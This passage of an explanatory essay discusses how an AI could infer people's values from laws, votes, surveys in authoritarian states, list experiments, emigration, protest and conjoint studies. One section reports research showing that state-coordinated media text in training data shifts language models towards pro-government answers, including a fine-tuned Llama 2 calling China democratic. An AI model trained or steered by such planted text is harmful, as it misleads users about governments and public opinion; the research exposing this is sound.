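An AI can learn something about ordinary people from laws that rich people wanted when the two groups want the same things. But Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across US states in 2012 and found that a state's policy agreed with its majority only about half the time. They also found that states where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it. An AI can therefore learn more from a state's law about how support for the policy compares with support in other states than about what most people in the state want.

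Laws can also stay in force long after opinion has changed, because repealing them takes time and votes. They also leave out much of what people care about, such as loyalty between friends. Worst of all, a law may reflect only the values of those who had power when it passed. For example, an AI that learned values from American law in 1850 would have learned that escaped slaves should be returned to their owners.

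### An AI that designs a rule to win votes

An AI can also aim for what people vote for without working out why they want it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using a game in which four players could earn real money. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which then grows by 60%. A rule divides the fund among the players.

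The choice of rule affects both fairness and how much people contribute. Suppose the three poorer players have 2 coins each and contribute them all. The table shows what each player has at the end of the round, including coins they kept:

| How the rule divides the fund | If the rich player gives all 10 coins | If the rich player gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | Rich 6.4, others 6.4 | Rich 12.4, others 2.4 |
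| By the number of coins each player gave | Rich 16, others 3.2 | Rich 10, others 3.2 |
| By the share of their own coins each player gave | Rich 6.4, others 6.4 | Rich 10, others 3.2 |

Under the first and third rules, the rich player does better by keeping everything, and the others then get less. The second rule encourages the rich player to contribute but preserves the inequality.

The researchers recorded thousands of games and trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Real players tried this rule, and the researchers used the new data to improve the simulation and repeat the process.

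In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use again:

| Rival | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Division by coins given | 60.8% |
| Division by share of own coins given | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their earnings | 57.2% |
| People who had trained for about an hour and were paid for each vote | 63.3% |

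The AI's rule resembled dividing the fund according to the share of their own coins each player gave, but it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half. When inequality was greatest, it had no reliable advantage over dividing the fund that way. A comparison with a rule trained on simulated earnings-maximisers shows why the behavioural model matters. When players started with unequal amounts, that rule gave most of the fund to the poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the group ended up with less.

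These votes are better evidence than most real votes. The players had tried both rules, and the chance of playing under a rule again equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less. But a player might have liked the AI's rule because it was fair, punished people who gave little, or paid well. The AI didn't have to learn which, so it would have little evidence about what people would want in a setting where those motives lead to different choices.

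Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win majority votes could favour the majority at a minority's expense. In their unequal games, the poorer players were always the majority. With three rich players and one poor one, the same training might produce a rule that neglects the poor player.

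## What people say about authoritarian governments

People who live under a repressive government have a reason to say they support it, whatever they think. When pollsters ask people in China directly, about 90% say they support the Chinese Communist Party. An AI that took these answers at face value would conclude that the Party suits its citizens better than most elected governments suit theirs.

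Suppose a share s of the population supports the government and says so, and a share f of everyone else claims to support it. Then

reported approval = s + (1 − s) × f

Many combinations of s and f give 90%:

| True support | Non-supporters who claim to support the government | Reported approval | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 90% | Unlimited |
| 70% | 67% | 90% | 1.5 |
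| 50% | 80% | 90% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 87.5% | 90% | 1.14 |

The 90% alone doesn't show which row is right. Changes over time are ambiguous too, because reported approval could fall from 90% to 80% if people liked the government less or if they became less afraid of it.

### Public and private preferences

The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of misreporting preference falsification. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines a private preference as what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they convey to others. People falsify their preferences when they choose a public preference that differs from their private one. Kuran used the idea to explain why communist governments that seemed secure collapsed so quickly around 1989.

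*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives four conditions for expecting this problem. Respondents have in mind a person or organisation that might learn their answers, believe it could work out what they said, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect someone to suffer if they don't give that answer. A question about the president from a stranger at the door may meet all four conditions.

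Whether these conditions are met depends on what respondents believe, so even an anonymous survey gets false answers if people don't believe it is anonymous. Similarly, if an AI asked users about their government and they thought the police could read the transcript, it would collect their public preferences, meaning the ones they are willing to express openly.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers can try to remove the fear by asking people for a number instead of an opinion. Suppose they divide 2,000 people at random into two equal groups. The control group reads three harmless statements:

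- I consider myself a sports fan.
- I like spicy food.
- I would rather live in the country than in a city.

The treatment group reads the same three and a fourth, "I support the president". Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. The groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so any difference comes from the fourth:

share who support the president = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

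If the means are 1.95 and 1.30, the difference is 0.65, so an estimated 65% of people support the president. If 90% claim to support the president when asked directly, the 25-point gap is an estimate of preference falsification.

Someone in the treatment group who answers "2" hasn't revealed their view of the president, but someone who answers "0" has, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people would reject all of them.

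The protection makes the estimate much less precise. Blair and colleagues calculate that list experiments are typically about 14 times noisier than direct questions. According to the corrected figures in *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is likely to be closer to the truth than a direct question only if the direct question is wrong by more than 5.6 points. A list experiment of that size can reliably detect misreporting only if the error exceeds 16 points. Of the 264 list experiments Blair and colleagues examined, 98 were so small that asking directly would probably have given a better estimate.

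### Two surveys in China

For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. The samples matched the 2010 census by age, gender, income and province. Respondents answered questions about the government directly and then in list form.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from lists |
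|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 85–89% | just over 50% |
| I wouldn't protest because I am afraid of the consequences | 8% of those unwilling to protest | nearly 40% of everyone |

The paper gives the average overstatement of support as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion. The rounded figures in the first three rows fit 28.5 better.

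Carter and colleagues think true support could be lower still, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. They point out that the list estimates were highest for the statement that names Xi, which is the riskiest to reject. But the direct answers fall in the same order, so people may like Xi more than the system.

Misreporting can also reverse comparisons between groups. Members of the Han majority were less likely than ethnic minorities to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but about 20 points more likely to support him in the list experiments. An AI that relied on the direct answers would conclude that the people the state represses most are also the most supportive of Xi. The 20-point estimate is uncertain because minorities make up less than a tenth of China's population, and Blair and colleagues calculate that even a sample of 2,000 can reliably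 detect only group differences above about 20 points.

Other list experiments in China have found smaller gaps. Wenfang Tang found almost no falsification in a face-to-face survey. Carter and colleagues object that some of its harmless statements, such as going to a sports match every week, were easy for others to check, and that interviewers have seen respondents count on their fingers. In an online survey in 2018, Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang found gaps of 14 points for trust in the central government and 5 for trust in local government. They found a larger gap for that spring's removal of the limit on presidential terms. About 60% of those who took a side supported it when asked directly, compared with about 37% in the lists. People may therefore hide their views on a particular decision more than their general distrust.

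Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used four list experiments in an online survey and found a gap of about 25 points between direct and indirect answers. Their respondents were younger, richer and more urban than the population. But *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents didn't give more politically correct answers after hearing that a survey had links to the Party. These respondents may have been answering honestly, or may already have assumed that the Party could see any survey.

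### Placebo tests in Russia

List experiments rely on people counting the items on a longer list as accurately as on a shorter one. Surveys about Vladimir Putin give good reason to doubt that they do.

In January 2015, Russians in a control group supported an average of 1.11 of three well-known politicians. In another group, whose list also included Putin, the average was 1.92. The difference put his support at 81%, compared with 86% when people answered directly. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Is Putin's popularity real?* that his ratings largely reflected sincere support.

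Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the work in late 2020 and 2021 for *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). By then Russia had become more repressive, and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had survived a poisoning and gone to prison. The list estimates for Putin were now 9 to 23 points below the direct ones, which could have meant that Russians had become more afraid. To help test that explanation, the researchers also ran placebo lists, which replaced Putin with people whom Russians had little reason to lie about, including the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist Party candidate.

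| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Estimate from lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin, June 2022, list of statements | 84% | 55% | 29 |
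| Castro, June 2022, list of statements | 54% | 23% | 31 |

In June 2021, the gap between direct answers and list estimates was as large for Brezhnev as for Putin. Russians had little reason to fear admitting that they didn't support Brezhnev, who died in 1982, so the lists themselves probably lowered the estimates. Researchers call this effect artificial deflation, which happens when people leave out more items as the list gets longer. Frye and colleagues cautiously conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

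If deflation affects every politician on a list, Navalny must have been considerably more popular than the polls suggested. Some people would then have hidden their support for him, while few hid their opposition to Putin. This is possible, because supporting a jailed opponent was riskier than declining to support Putin. About a third of Russians openly declined to support Putin in 2021, so it may have felt fairly safe. But deflation may differ between politicians, in which case the lists can't measure anyone's popularity.

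These results weaken the Chinese evidence on support. Carter and colleagues found that their gap was nearly three times as large as the Russian one from 2015, but the later Russian gaps were similar to theirs, as were some of the placebo gaps. Their lists also consisted of statements, the format with the most deflation in Russia, and they describe no placebo test. However, they surveyed people online, whereas Frye and colleagues did so in person. Frye and colleagues mention an online experiment in Russia in which the error went the other way and made Putin look more popular.

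The Chinese result on fear is harder to explain away. Deflation lowers estimates, and here the list estimate was much higher than the direct one. Careless answers could raise it, because someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, which looks like 50% support for the extra statement. If a share c of respondents answer this way, then

estimate = (1 − c) × true share + c × 0.5

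About 5% of all respondents admitted to fear (8% of the 64% who said they wouldn't protest). For random answers to raise a true 5% to 40%, 78% of respondents would have to answer at random. The wording probably explains some of the rise, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for government policy, while separate lists let them agree with both. Even so, many more people were probably afraid than said so.

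### What to make of 90%

Blair and colleagues combined 21 studies in which researchers expected people to overstate their support for authoritarian governments. The gap between direct questions and list experiments averaged 14.2 points, but it varied a lot. In a new setting, the gap has about an even chance of being between 4.5 and 23.9 points, and a 95% chance of being between −14 and +42.

An AI that knew nothing else about a country could start by using these figures to lower a reported 90% to about 76%, with an even chance that the true figure is between 66% and 86%. The 76% estimate would be too low if artificial deflation is common, and too high if frightened people don't trust lists to hide their answers. Of the 166 list experiments that Blair and colleagues could check, 160 passed a standard test for design problems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Russian lists also did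 well on most checks, and researchers found the deflation only by using placebos.

An AI could learn little about people's values even from an accurate figure for support, because people can support a government for very different reasons, just as they had very different reasons for voting against data centers.

### Support that depends on the news

Researchers use list experiments to try to uncover people's private views. But a government that controls the news can also change those views, so that people support it sincerely.

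*Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Putin's reputation for being popular makes people support him. The researchers ran four surveys in Russia in 2020 and 2021, when about two thirds of Russians approved of him. That was a clear majority but well below the level of a few years earlier, so they could truthfully describe it as good or bad news. One group read that the percentage showed a strong and stable majority supporting Putin, another read that the same percentage was lower than in recent years, and a control group read neither.

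The bad news reduced support by 6 to 11 percentage points, while the good news made no measurable difference. In the largest survey, with more than 16,000 people, support was 56% in the control group and 45% in the group that read the bad news.

The bad news might only have made people more willing to admit opposition they already felt. If so, it should have had little effect in a list experiment. But when Buckley and colleagues combined the two, the list estimate of support fell by 12 points, from 56% to 44%. Artificial deflation shouldn't matter much in this comparison, because both groups answered the same lists and the error cancels out. So some people's private support seems to have changed after they read a short statement about the polls. The researchers measured it immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted.

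They suggest that the good news had no effect because people already believed it. That explanation is only partly convincing, since they cite a poll in which only about 42% of Russians thought most citizens supported the president. They also suggest that people may pay more attention to bad news.

Sudden rises in support may be less sincere. Henry Hale, in *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade*, combined a list experiment with a survey that questioned the same Russians before and after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Three quarters of those who rallied to Putin were hiding their real views to at least some degree. Most of his total support could still have been genuine, because those who rallied were a minority of his supporters.

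A learner therefore has to decide how much weight to give sincere support that depends on controlled news. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman compared many countries in *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* and found that approval in autocracies tends to be higher where the government secretly censors the media, and that it falls when citizens notice the censorship. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many people wouldn't endorse their own opinion if they knew how the government had shaped it. If the AI is meant to follow values that people would endorse on reflection, it should give such support less weight. But it shouldn't assume that a free press would turn everyone against the government, since 45% to 60% of Russians who had read the bad news about Putin still supported him.

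### Wanting less because less is possible

People can also stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing one's aims, as an injured runner might by taking up chess. Unlike the runner, the fox doesn't realise why he changed his mind and believes the grapes really are sour.

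The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to want little, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they are doing. In a 1944 survey near Calcutta that he cited as an example, far fewer widows than widowers said their health was poor, although widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't protest until a government programme taught them that their conditions were unhealthy.

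People under an authoritarian government may stop wanting a free newspaper or a real election. Suppose a teacher, a driver and a retired clerk all say they don't care about electing their mayor. The teacher does care, but is afraid to say so. The driver would care if he knew most of his neighbours did. The clerk gave up on the idea decades ago and now finds politics tiresome. A list experiment could correct for the teacher's answer, and accurate news might change the driver's. The clerk might start to care only after living with elections for some years, and might never care, since plenty of people in democracies find politics tiresome too.

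The clerk would sincerely give the same answer whether she had adapted to having no vote or had never wanted one, so an AI can't tell from it which is true (the likelihood ratio is about 1). Nussbaum's solution was a list of things that everyone should be able to do or have, such as good health, education and a part in political life, whether or not they currently ask for them. A designer who adopted this list would be adding a view about what is good for people, which is another normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Adopting it could also be dangerous, because an AI could override almost anyone by dismissing their contentment as adaptation.

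The danger is smaller if the AI gives people options instead of outcomes. If the clerk gets a vote she doesn't want, she can stay at home on election day. But if the AI takes her word that she doesn't care about voting, and she would have come to value it, she loses something she can't easily get back. When an AI is unsure whether people have adapted to having few options, it should therefore lean towards giving them more.

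### State media in the training data

Governments also influence the text that language models learn from, which makes it harder for a model to correct for all this by using what else it has learned about how people live. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes how censors delete posts, citizens avoid writing things that could get them punished, and the state publishes large amounts of text itself. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a model that learns from Chinese text learns mostly from an internet the government controls. Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks.

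In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence through six studies. They began by searching CulturaX, a large open collection of training text, for five-word sequences that also appear in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, which are the ones an AI would most need to learn what people think of their government.

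Companies don't publish their training data and might have filtered out text from state-coordinated media. To check, the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from these media. The models completed the phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages. This suggests that the models had seen the phrases in training, probably many times.

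The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on state-coordinated documents. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. In one example from their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the model called China an autocratic country before the extra training and a democratic one afterwards. The researchers warn in the article that models are more sensitive to text they have seen recently, so the same documents would probably have less effect if mixed into ordinary training.

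Two further studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. In a blind test, nine people judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked. The researchers also looked at 37 countries where one language dominates. Asking in the local language tended to produce answers more favourable to the government than asking in English where the press was less free, but made little difference where the press was free. The researchers have since found similar results with newer models, including GPT-5.5.

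Comparing countries can't prove that state media caused the difference. People in countries with little press freedom might really like their governments more, and a model that learned from their honest writing would show the same pattern. The experiment with Llama 2 shows that state media can have this effect, but not how much of the difference in commercial models state media explains.

For a value learner, this means that a survey and a language model aren't independent sources. In a repressive country, fear and state media may shape both the survey answers and the posts the model learns from. If the survey finds 90% approval and a model that imitates the country's citizens predicts 88%, an AI that treats the second figure as confirming the first may be counting the same pressure twice.

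Asking the model in English doesn't solve the problem, because English text about China comes largely from foreigners and emigrants, whose views may differ from residents' views. Developers could remove documents that match state media, but they can't restore posts that censors deleted or that people were too afraid to write. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence language models on purpose, though they expect governments to try. Governments would have a much stronger reason to do so if an AI used such models to decide what a population wants.

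## Emigration, protest and choices between societies

Fear and state media can distort what people say about their government, so it helps to look at their actions. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing company or state. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Under authoritarian rule, exit usually means emigrating and voice often means protesting. People can lose much more by doing either than by answering a survey, since an emigrant may give up a home and a profession, and a protester may end up in prison. They are therefore unlikely to emigrate or protest without a strong reason, but many people with a strong reason will do neither.

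### What a move reveals

Someone who emigrates compares two whole lives, and the government is only one part of each. Roughly, a person moves if

gain in income + gain in freedom + gain in everything else > cost of moving

where any of the gains can be negative. Take a nurse in Manila who has an offer from a hospital in Saudi Arabia. The higher pay is worth 10 points to her, the loss of political freedom costs her 3, and leaving her family costs 4. She comes out 3 points ahead, so she goes. Her colleague, who doesn't care about politics, would come out 6 points ahead and goes too. An AI that saw only the two moves couldn't tell which nurse minds living under an absolute monarchy. A Hungarian nurse who moves to Germany is just as hard to interpret, because Germany offers both higher pay and stronger democratic institutions.

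Many migrants move to rich autocracies. Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth (2024), in *Bringing Autocracy Home?*, report that the six Gulf monarchies have less than 1% of the world's people but 17% of its migrants. Counting every move as a vote for the destination's government would probably overstate how much people admire these governments.

### Emigration from weakening democracies

A sudden political change can help separate political reasons for emigrating from pay, because wages abroad usually change more slowly. In *Voting with Their Feet*, Razin (2025) tested whether emigration rose after democratic institutions weakened. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in emigration from an affected country with the change over the same years in unaffected ones. The difference between the two changes estimates the effect, provided that emigration would otherwise have changed by the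 same amount in both.

Razin dates the change in Israel to 2017, when police were investigating the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for corruption. His government later tried to weaken the courts. Emigration rose more in Israel, relative to the size of the labour force, than in 29 other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Razin puts the effect at about 7% in one passage and about one percentage point in another. Because the usual rate was 3% to 4%, a rise of one percentage point is roughly four times as large as a rise of 7%. In a wider comparison of OECD countries from 1995 to 2023, the estimate implies that emigration was about 55% higher after a shift from liberal to illiberal government.

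These estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Israel is the only affected country in the first comparison, and the years after 2017 cover the pandemic and the start of the war in Gaza. The comparison group contains Hungary and Poland, which Razin elsewhere treats as weakening democracies. Hungary's shift towards weaker democracy came in 2010. In May 2011 Germany and Austria opened their labour markets to Hungarians, which gave them a new reason to leave, whatever they thought of their government. Razin reports that emigration from Poland gradually fell after the country's shift in 2015.

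Razin also cites research finding that emigration rises at first when a country becomes more democratic, because the new government lifts restrictions on leaving. Anyone who took more departures as a sign of worse government would wrongly conclude that these countries were becoming worse governed.

Asking people about their views before they leave could help. For his book *Democratic Drain*, the political scientist Justin Gest used surveys and interviews of people considering emigration. A review of the book, The UnPopulist's *Does Immigration Lead to ‘Democratic Drain’ and Illiberalism in Native Countries?*, reports that prospective migrants from Eastern Europe scored 0.41 and their compatriots 0.44 on a scale where lower scores mean more liberal views. Gest argues that emigration therefore drains a country of its democrats.

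The review objects that people can say they might move without committing to anything, so those who say it may differ from those who go. Democratic decline may also cause the emigration rather than result from it. One Hungarian told Gest that people who had once begged her to stay and help change the country were now leaving too.

If opponents of a government do leave more often, surveys of the people who remain will be misleading. If 10 opponents leave a town with 50 supporters and 50 opponents, support rises from 50% to 56%, although nobody has changed their mind. But emigration doesn't always help the government. In 2026, after years of emigration, Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán's government by a wide margin. The review also cites a study of nineteenth-century Sweden, where regions that lost more people to the United States became more politically active, apparently because those who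 stayed had more bargaining power.

### Indians who moved to the Gulf

A field experiment by Gaikwad and colleagues comes closer to isolating what migrants think of a political system. The Gulf states offer Indian migrants better pay and public services than they have at home, but less political freedom. Migrants who judge governments by prosperity should therefore come to think less of democracy, while those who value democratic institutions for their own sake should come to think more of it.

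The researchers worked with the government of Mizoram, a state in north-east India, and with local organisations to find people who wanted to work abroad. They offered a randomly chosen group of them help getting hospitality jobs in the Gulf. Nearly 25% of this group moved, compared with 3% of the control group, and most of the movers were still abroad more than two years later.

The group that received the offer trusted Indian democratic institutions significantly more than the control group did, and was no more willing to give up democracy for economic growth. Its members also discussed politics more and, when at home, went to more rallies and community meetings, though voting from abroad was difficult. In interviews, most migrants praised how well the Gulf states were run but had also come to appreciate India's institutions. Their relatives in Mizoram benefited from the money they sent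 home but showed no such change, so extra income probably doesn't explain the migrants' change in attitudes.

Because the offer was random, the difference between the groups can't be explained by people who already valued democracy choosing to migrate. But three quarters of the group offered help never moved, and the offer itself could have raised their trust, because the programme involved their own state government. The offer changed where only about 22 people in 100 lived, so if it worked only through migration, the effect on those who moved because of it must be about 4.5 times the average difference between the groups.

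The migrants had also grown up in a democracy, and they lived in the Gulf as foreign workers with little prospect of citizenship. A Saudi or Emirati citizen might judge the same government differently.

### People who cannot leave

Around 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, out of a population of about 18 million. About 200,000 left in 1960 alone. The government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and only about 20,000 people got out in 1962. The Wall was better evidence of what East Germans wanted than the fall in departures, which could be misread as a sudden rise in contentment. The government would have had little reason to build the Wall if it had expected people to stay.

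States can also block exit by refusing passports, charging for exit permits or punishing the relatives of people who leave. The UnPopulist's review attributes many of the twentieth century's restrictions on emigration to fear of what dissidents might do from abroad. Other governments have found it useful to let unhappy people leave, as Cuba did in 1980 when it allowed about 125,000 people to go by boat from the port of Mariel. Such departures can reduce protest without making anyone who remains happier.

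Even where the border is open, poverty, illness and responsibility for relatives keep people at home, and other countries turn many applicants away. A quarter or more of Syria's population left during the civil war, but it would be wrong to conclude that everyone who stayed was satisfied. Comparing people who had a similar chance to leave, such as those who already held a second passport, would be more informative.

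### How quiet streets can fill

According to official results, the ruling party's list won 98.85% of the vote in East Germany's local elections in May 1989. In September, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left within weeks. In Leipzig, the crowd at the Monday demonstrations grew from about 1,000 in early September to about 70,000 on 9 October and at least 300,000 by early November. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

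Hirschman had thought that exit tends to weaken voice, because the most dissatisfied people leave and stop complaining. In 1993 he concluded that exit had set off voice in East Germany. The departures showed everyone else how many people were unhappy. Some early demonstrators in Leipzig chanted "We want out", and later crowds chanted "We're staying here".

Timur Kuran, who developed the idea of preference falsification, explained the speed of such revolts with thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. It is low for people who hate the government and aren't easily frightened, and high for people who are afraid or fairly content. Here are three towns with ten residents each:

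| Town | Residents' thresholds | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| C | 0, and nine people who would never join | 1 |

In town B, one of the ten residents protests alone, a second joins after seeing the first, a third joins after seeing two, and so on until all ten are protesting. Town A is the same except that its second resident joins only after seeing two protesters, so nobody joins the first.

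Town C is just as quiet as town A, but nine of its residents support the government, whereas everyone in town A would protest if enough others did. The quiet is equally likely under either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1), so observing it doesn't help distinguish between them. A small event that made one person in town A slightly braver would lead everyone there to protest, but the same event would have no effect in town C.

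Nobody can see other people's thresholds, so a revolt can surprise even the people who take part in it. In a survey some months after the Wall opened, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who studied the Leipzig demonstrations, argued that people are unsure how bad the government is and treat turnout as evidence. They learn little from committed activists, who would protest anyway, and more from ordinary people who turn up. They also compare the turnout with what they expected, so a disappointing crowd can end a movement.

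An AI could weigh protests in much the same way, and it should also consider how much protesters risked at the time. On 9 October, many people in Leipzig feared that the police would shoot, as Chinese troops had done in Beijing in June. Joining the crowd that night was much stronger evidence of opposition than joining it in November, when most of the danger had passed. Once a government is clearly falling, preference falsification can even reverse, because people who supported it have a reason to pretend they never did.

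### A common enemy

People who want to end the same regime may disagree about what should replace it. Many of the dissidents who organised East Germany's opposition wanted a reformed but independent country. In the free election of March 1990, an alliance of groups they had founded won 2.9% of the vote, while the alliance that promised rapid unification with West Germany won 48%. The renamed ruling party won 16%. An observer who had inferred the protesters' goals from the views of the best-known dissidents would have been wrong about what most voters wanted.

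Some revolts bring new autocrats to power. In Iran in 1979, liberals, communists and religious conservatives helped overthrow the shah, and the clerics who took control then crushed their former allies. Egyptians forced out Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, a general, led a coup in 2013 and became president in 2014. Protests like these are good evidence that people reject a particular ruler, but weaker evidence that they reject authoritarian rule, because some protesters want an authoritarian government of their own.

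### Putting a price on free elections

A survey experiment can separate features of a society that come together when people actually emigrate or revolt. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed in whether they had free elections and public health insurance, how rich and how equal they were, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, and how much the respondent would earn there.

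Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a society's appeal. Dividing one effect by another gives a price:

price of free elections = effect of free elections / effect of one extra average income

If elections add 2 points to a society's rating and an extra average income adds 1, elections are worth two average incomes. Someone on an average income would need to earn three times as much in a society without elections to find it equally attractive.

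By this method, the price was 168% of the average monthly income in Brazil, 236% in France and 219% in the United States, or about $2,100, $9,700 and $13,200 a month in dollars adjusted for local prices. An extra dollar matters more to poorer people, so they will accept a smaller sum for something they value just as highly. The sixfold gap in dollars between Brazil and the United States therefore doesn't mean that Americans care six times as much about elections.

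The exact multiples are uncertain. Respondents saw personal incomes of only 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so nobody was offered a tripled income. The researchers extended a straight line far beyond that range, and if each extra dollar matters less than the last, the real price would be higher. The prices are also based on the ratings, whereas the paper's rounded effects on choices imply a price of roughly four to five average incomes.

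The researchers estimate that if two societies differed only in whether they held elections, about 75% of people would choose the one that did, leaving a minority that the averages don't show. In France, a slight majority would choose a society without elections if it had public health insurance and rewarded effort, and the democratic society did neither.

### Large differences between countries

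In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026) repeated the exercise in eight countries in spring 2025. They widened the range of incomes and added a feature, how often people are afraid to walk alone at night. The Chinese and Indian samples covered only cities.

| Country | Effect of free elections on choice, in points | Median price, as a share of average income | Best single predictor of choice |
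|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 49 | 170% | Free elections |
| United States | about 25 | 119% | Free elections |
| Mexico | about 25 | 90% | Own income |
| South Africa | about 25 | 80% | Own income |
| Philippines | 19 | 67% | Own income |
| India | 10 | 46% | Own income |
| Singapore | 15 | 41% | Safety |
| China | 9 | 27% | Own income |

An effect of 49 points means that when only one society in a pair had free elections, Argentines chose it about 74% of the time, averaged over the other features that varied. In China the figure was about 54%, so people chose the society with free elections only slightly more often than the one without.

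The American price is about half the 2023 figure, although the paper's abstract still gives it as twice the average income. The wider range of incomes and the addition of safety may explain the drop. If so, the price of elections depends partly on what else researchers include in the comparison.

The new results confirm that the value people place on elections, when measured in money, depends on the incomes on offer. Elections influenced choices about equally whether the societies offered high or low incomes, but people would give up two to four times as much income for elections when incomes were high.

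People in all eight countries valued income and safety highly, but differed much more on elections. Country of residence accounted for 54% of the explained differences between individuals in how much they valued elections, and for less than a third of those differences for income or safety.

Fear, controlled news and adaptive preferences could all lower the measured value of elections in China and Singapore. They can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of elections was almost as small in India, where people vote regularly. Some of the difference may come from beliefs rather than values. People who thought their fellow citizens weren't ready for democracy put less value on elections. Someone who expects elections to bring chaos may still want a say in government as much as anyone else.

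### Elections or safety

Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, asked about 1,000 people in each of Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States which of two invented countries they would rather be born and grow up in. The countries differed in ten ways. The table shows how much the worst version of some of these features reduced the chance that people chose a country, compared with the best version:

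| Change | Effect on choice, in points |
|---|---|
| From free and fair elections to unfair elections, unelected elites, hereditary rule or military coups | −14 to −21 |
| From very safe to very dangerous | −21 |
| From freedom to speak and organise to severe repression | −12 |
| From being richer than most to being poorer than most | −12 |
| From a leader who must respect the courts and legislature to one who can almost always bypass them | −7 |

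These effects aren't directly comparable with the ones in the eight-country study, which used a different statistical model.

People usually preferred a country with free elections and worse conditions, such as poverty or corruption, to one with better conditions and no free elections. Safety was the exception, as they generally chose a very safe country without free elections over a very dangerous one with them. Chu and colleagues suggest that this is why authoritarian governments so often portray democracies as violent. A person who chooses the safe country may still strongly dislike authoritarian rule but fear being attacked more.

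Chu and colleagues found only small differences between countries, while Adsera and colleagues found large ones. This may be partly because the studies share only two countries, India and the United States, and only the second includes Argentina and China, which had the highest and lowest prices. The wording may also matter, because Chu and colleagues named the alternatives to free elections, and people who could tolerate an unelected government in the abstract may still object to a military coup.

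### Is the dislike of authoritarian rule universal?

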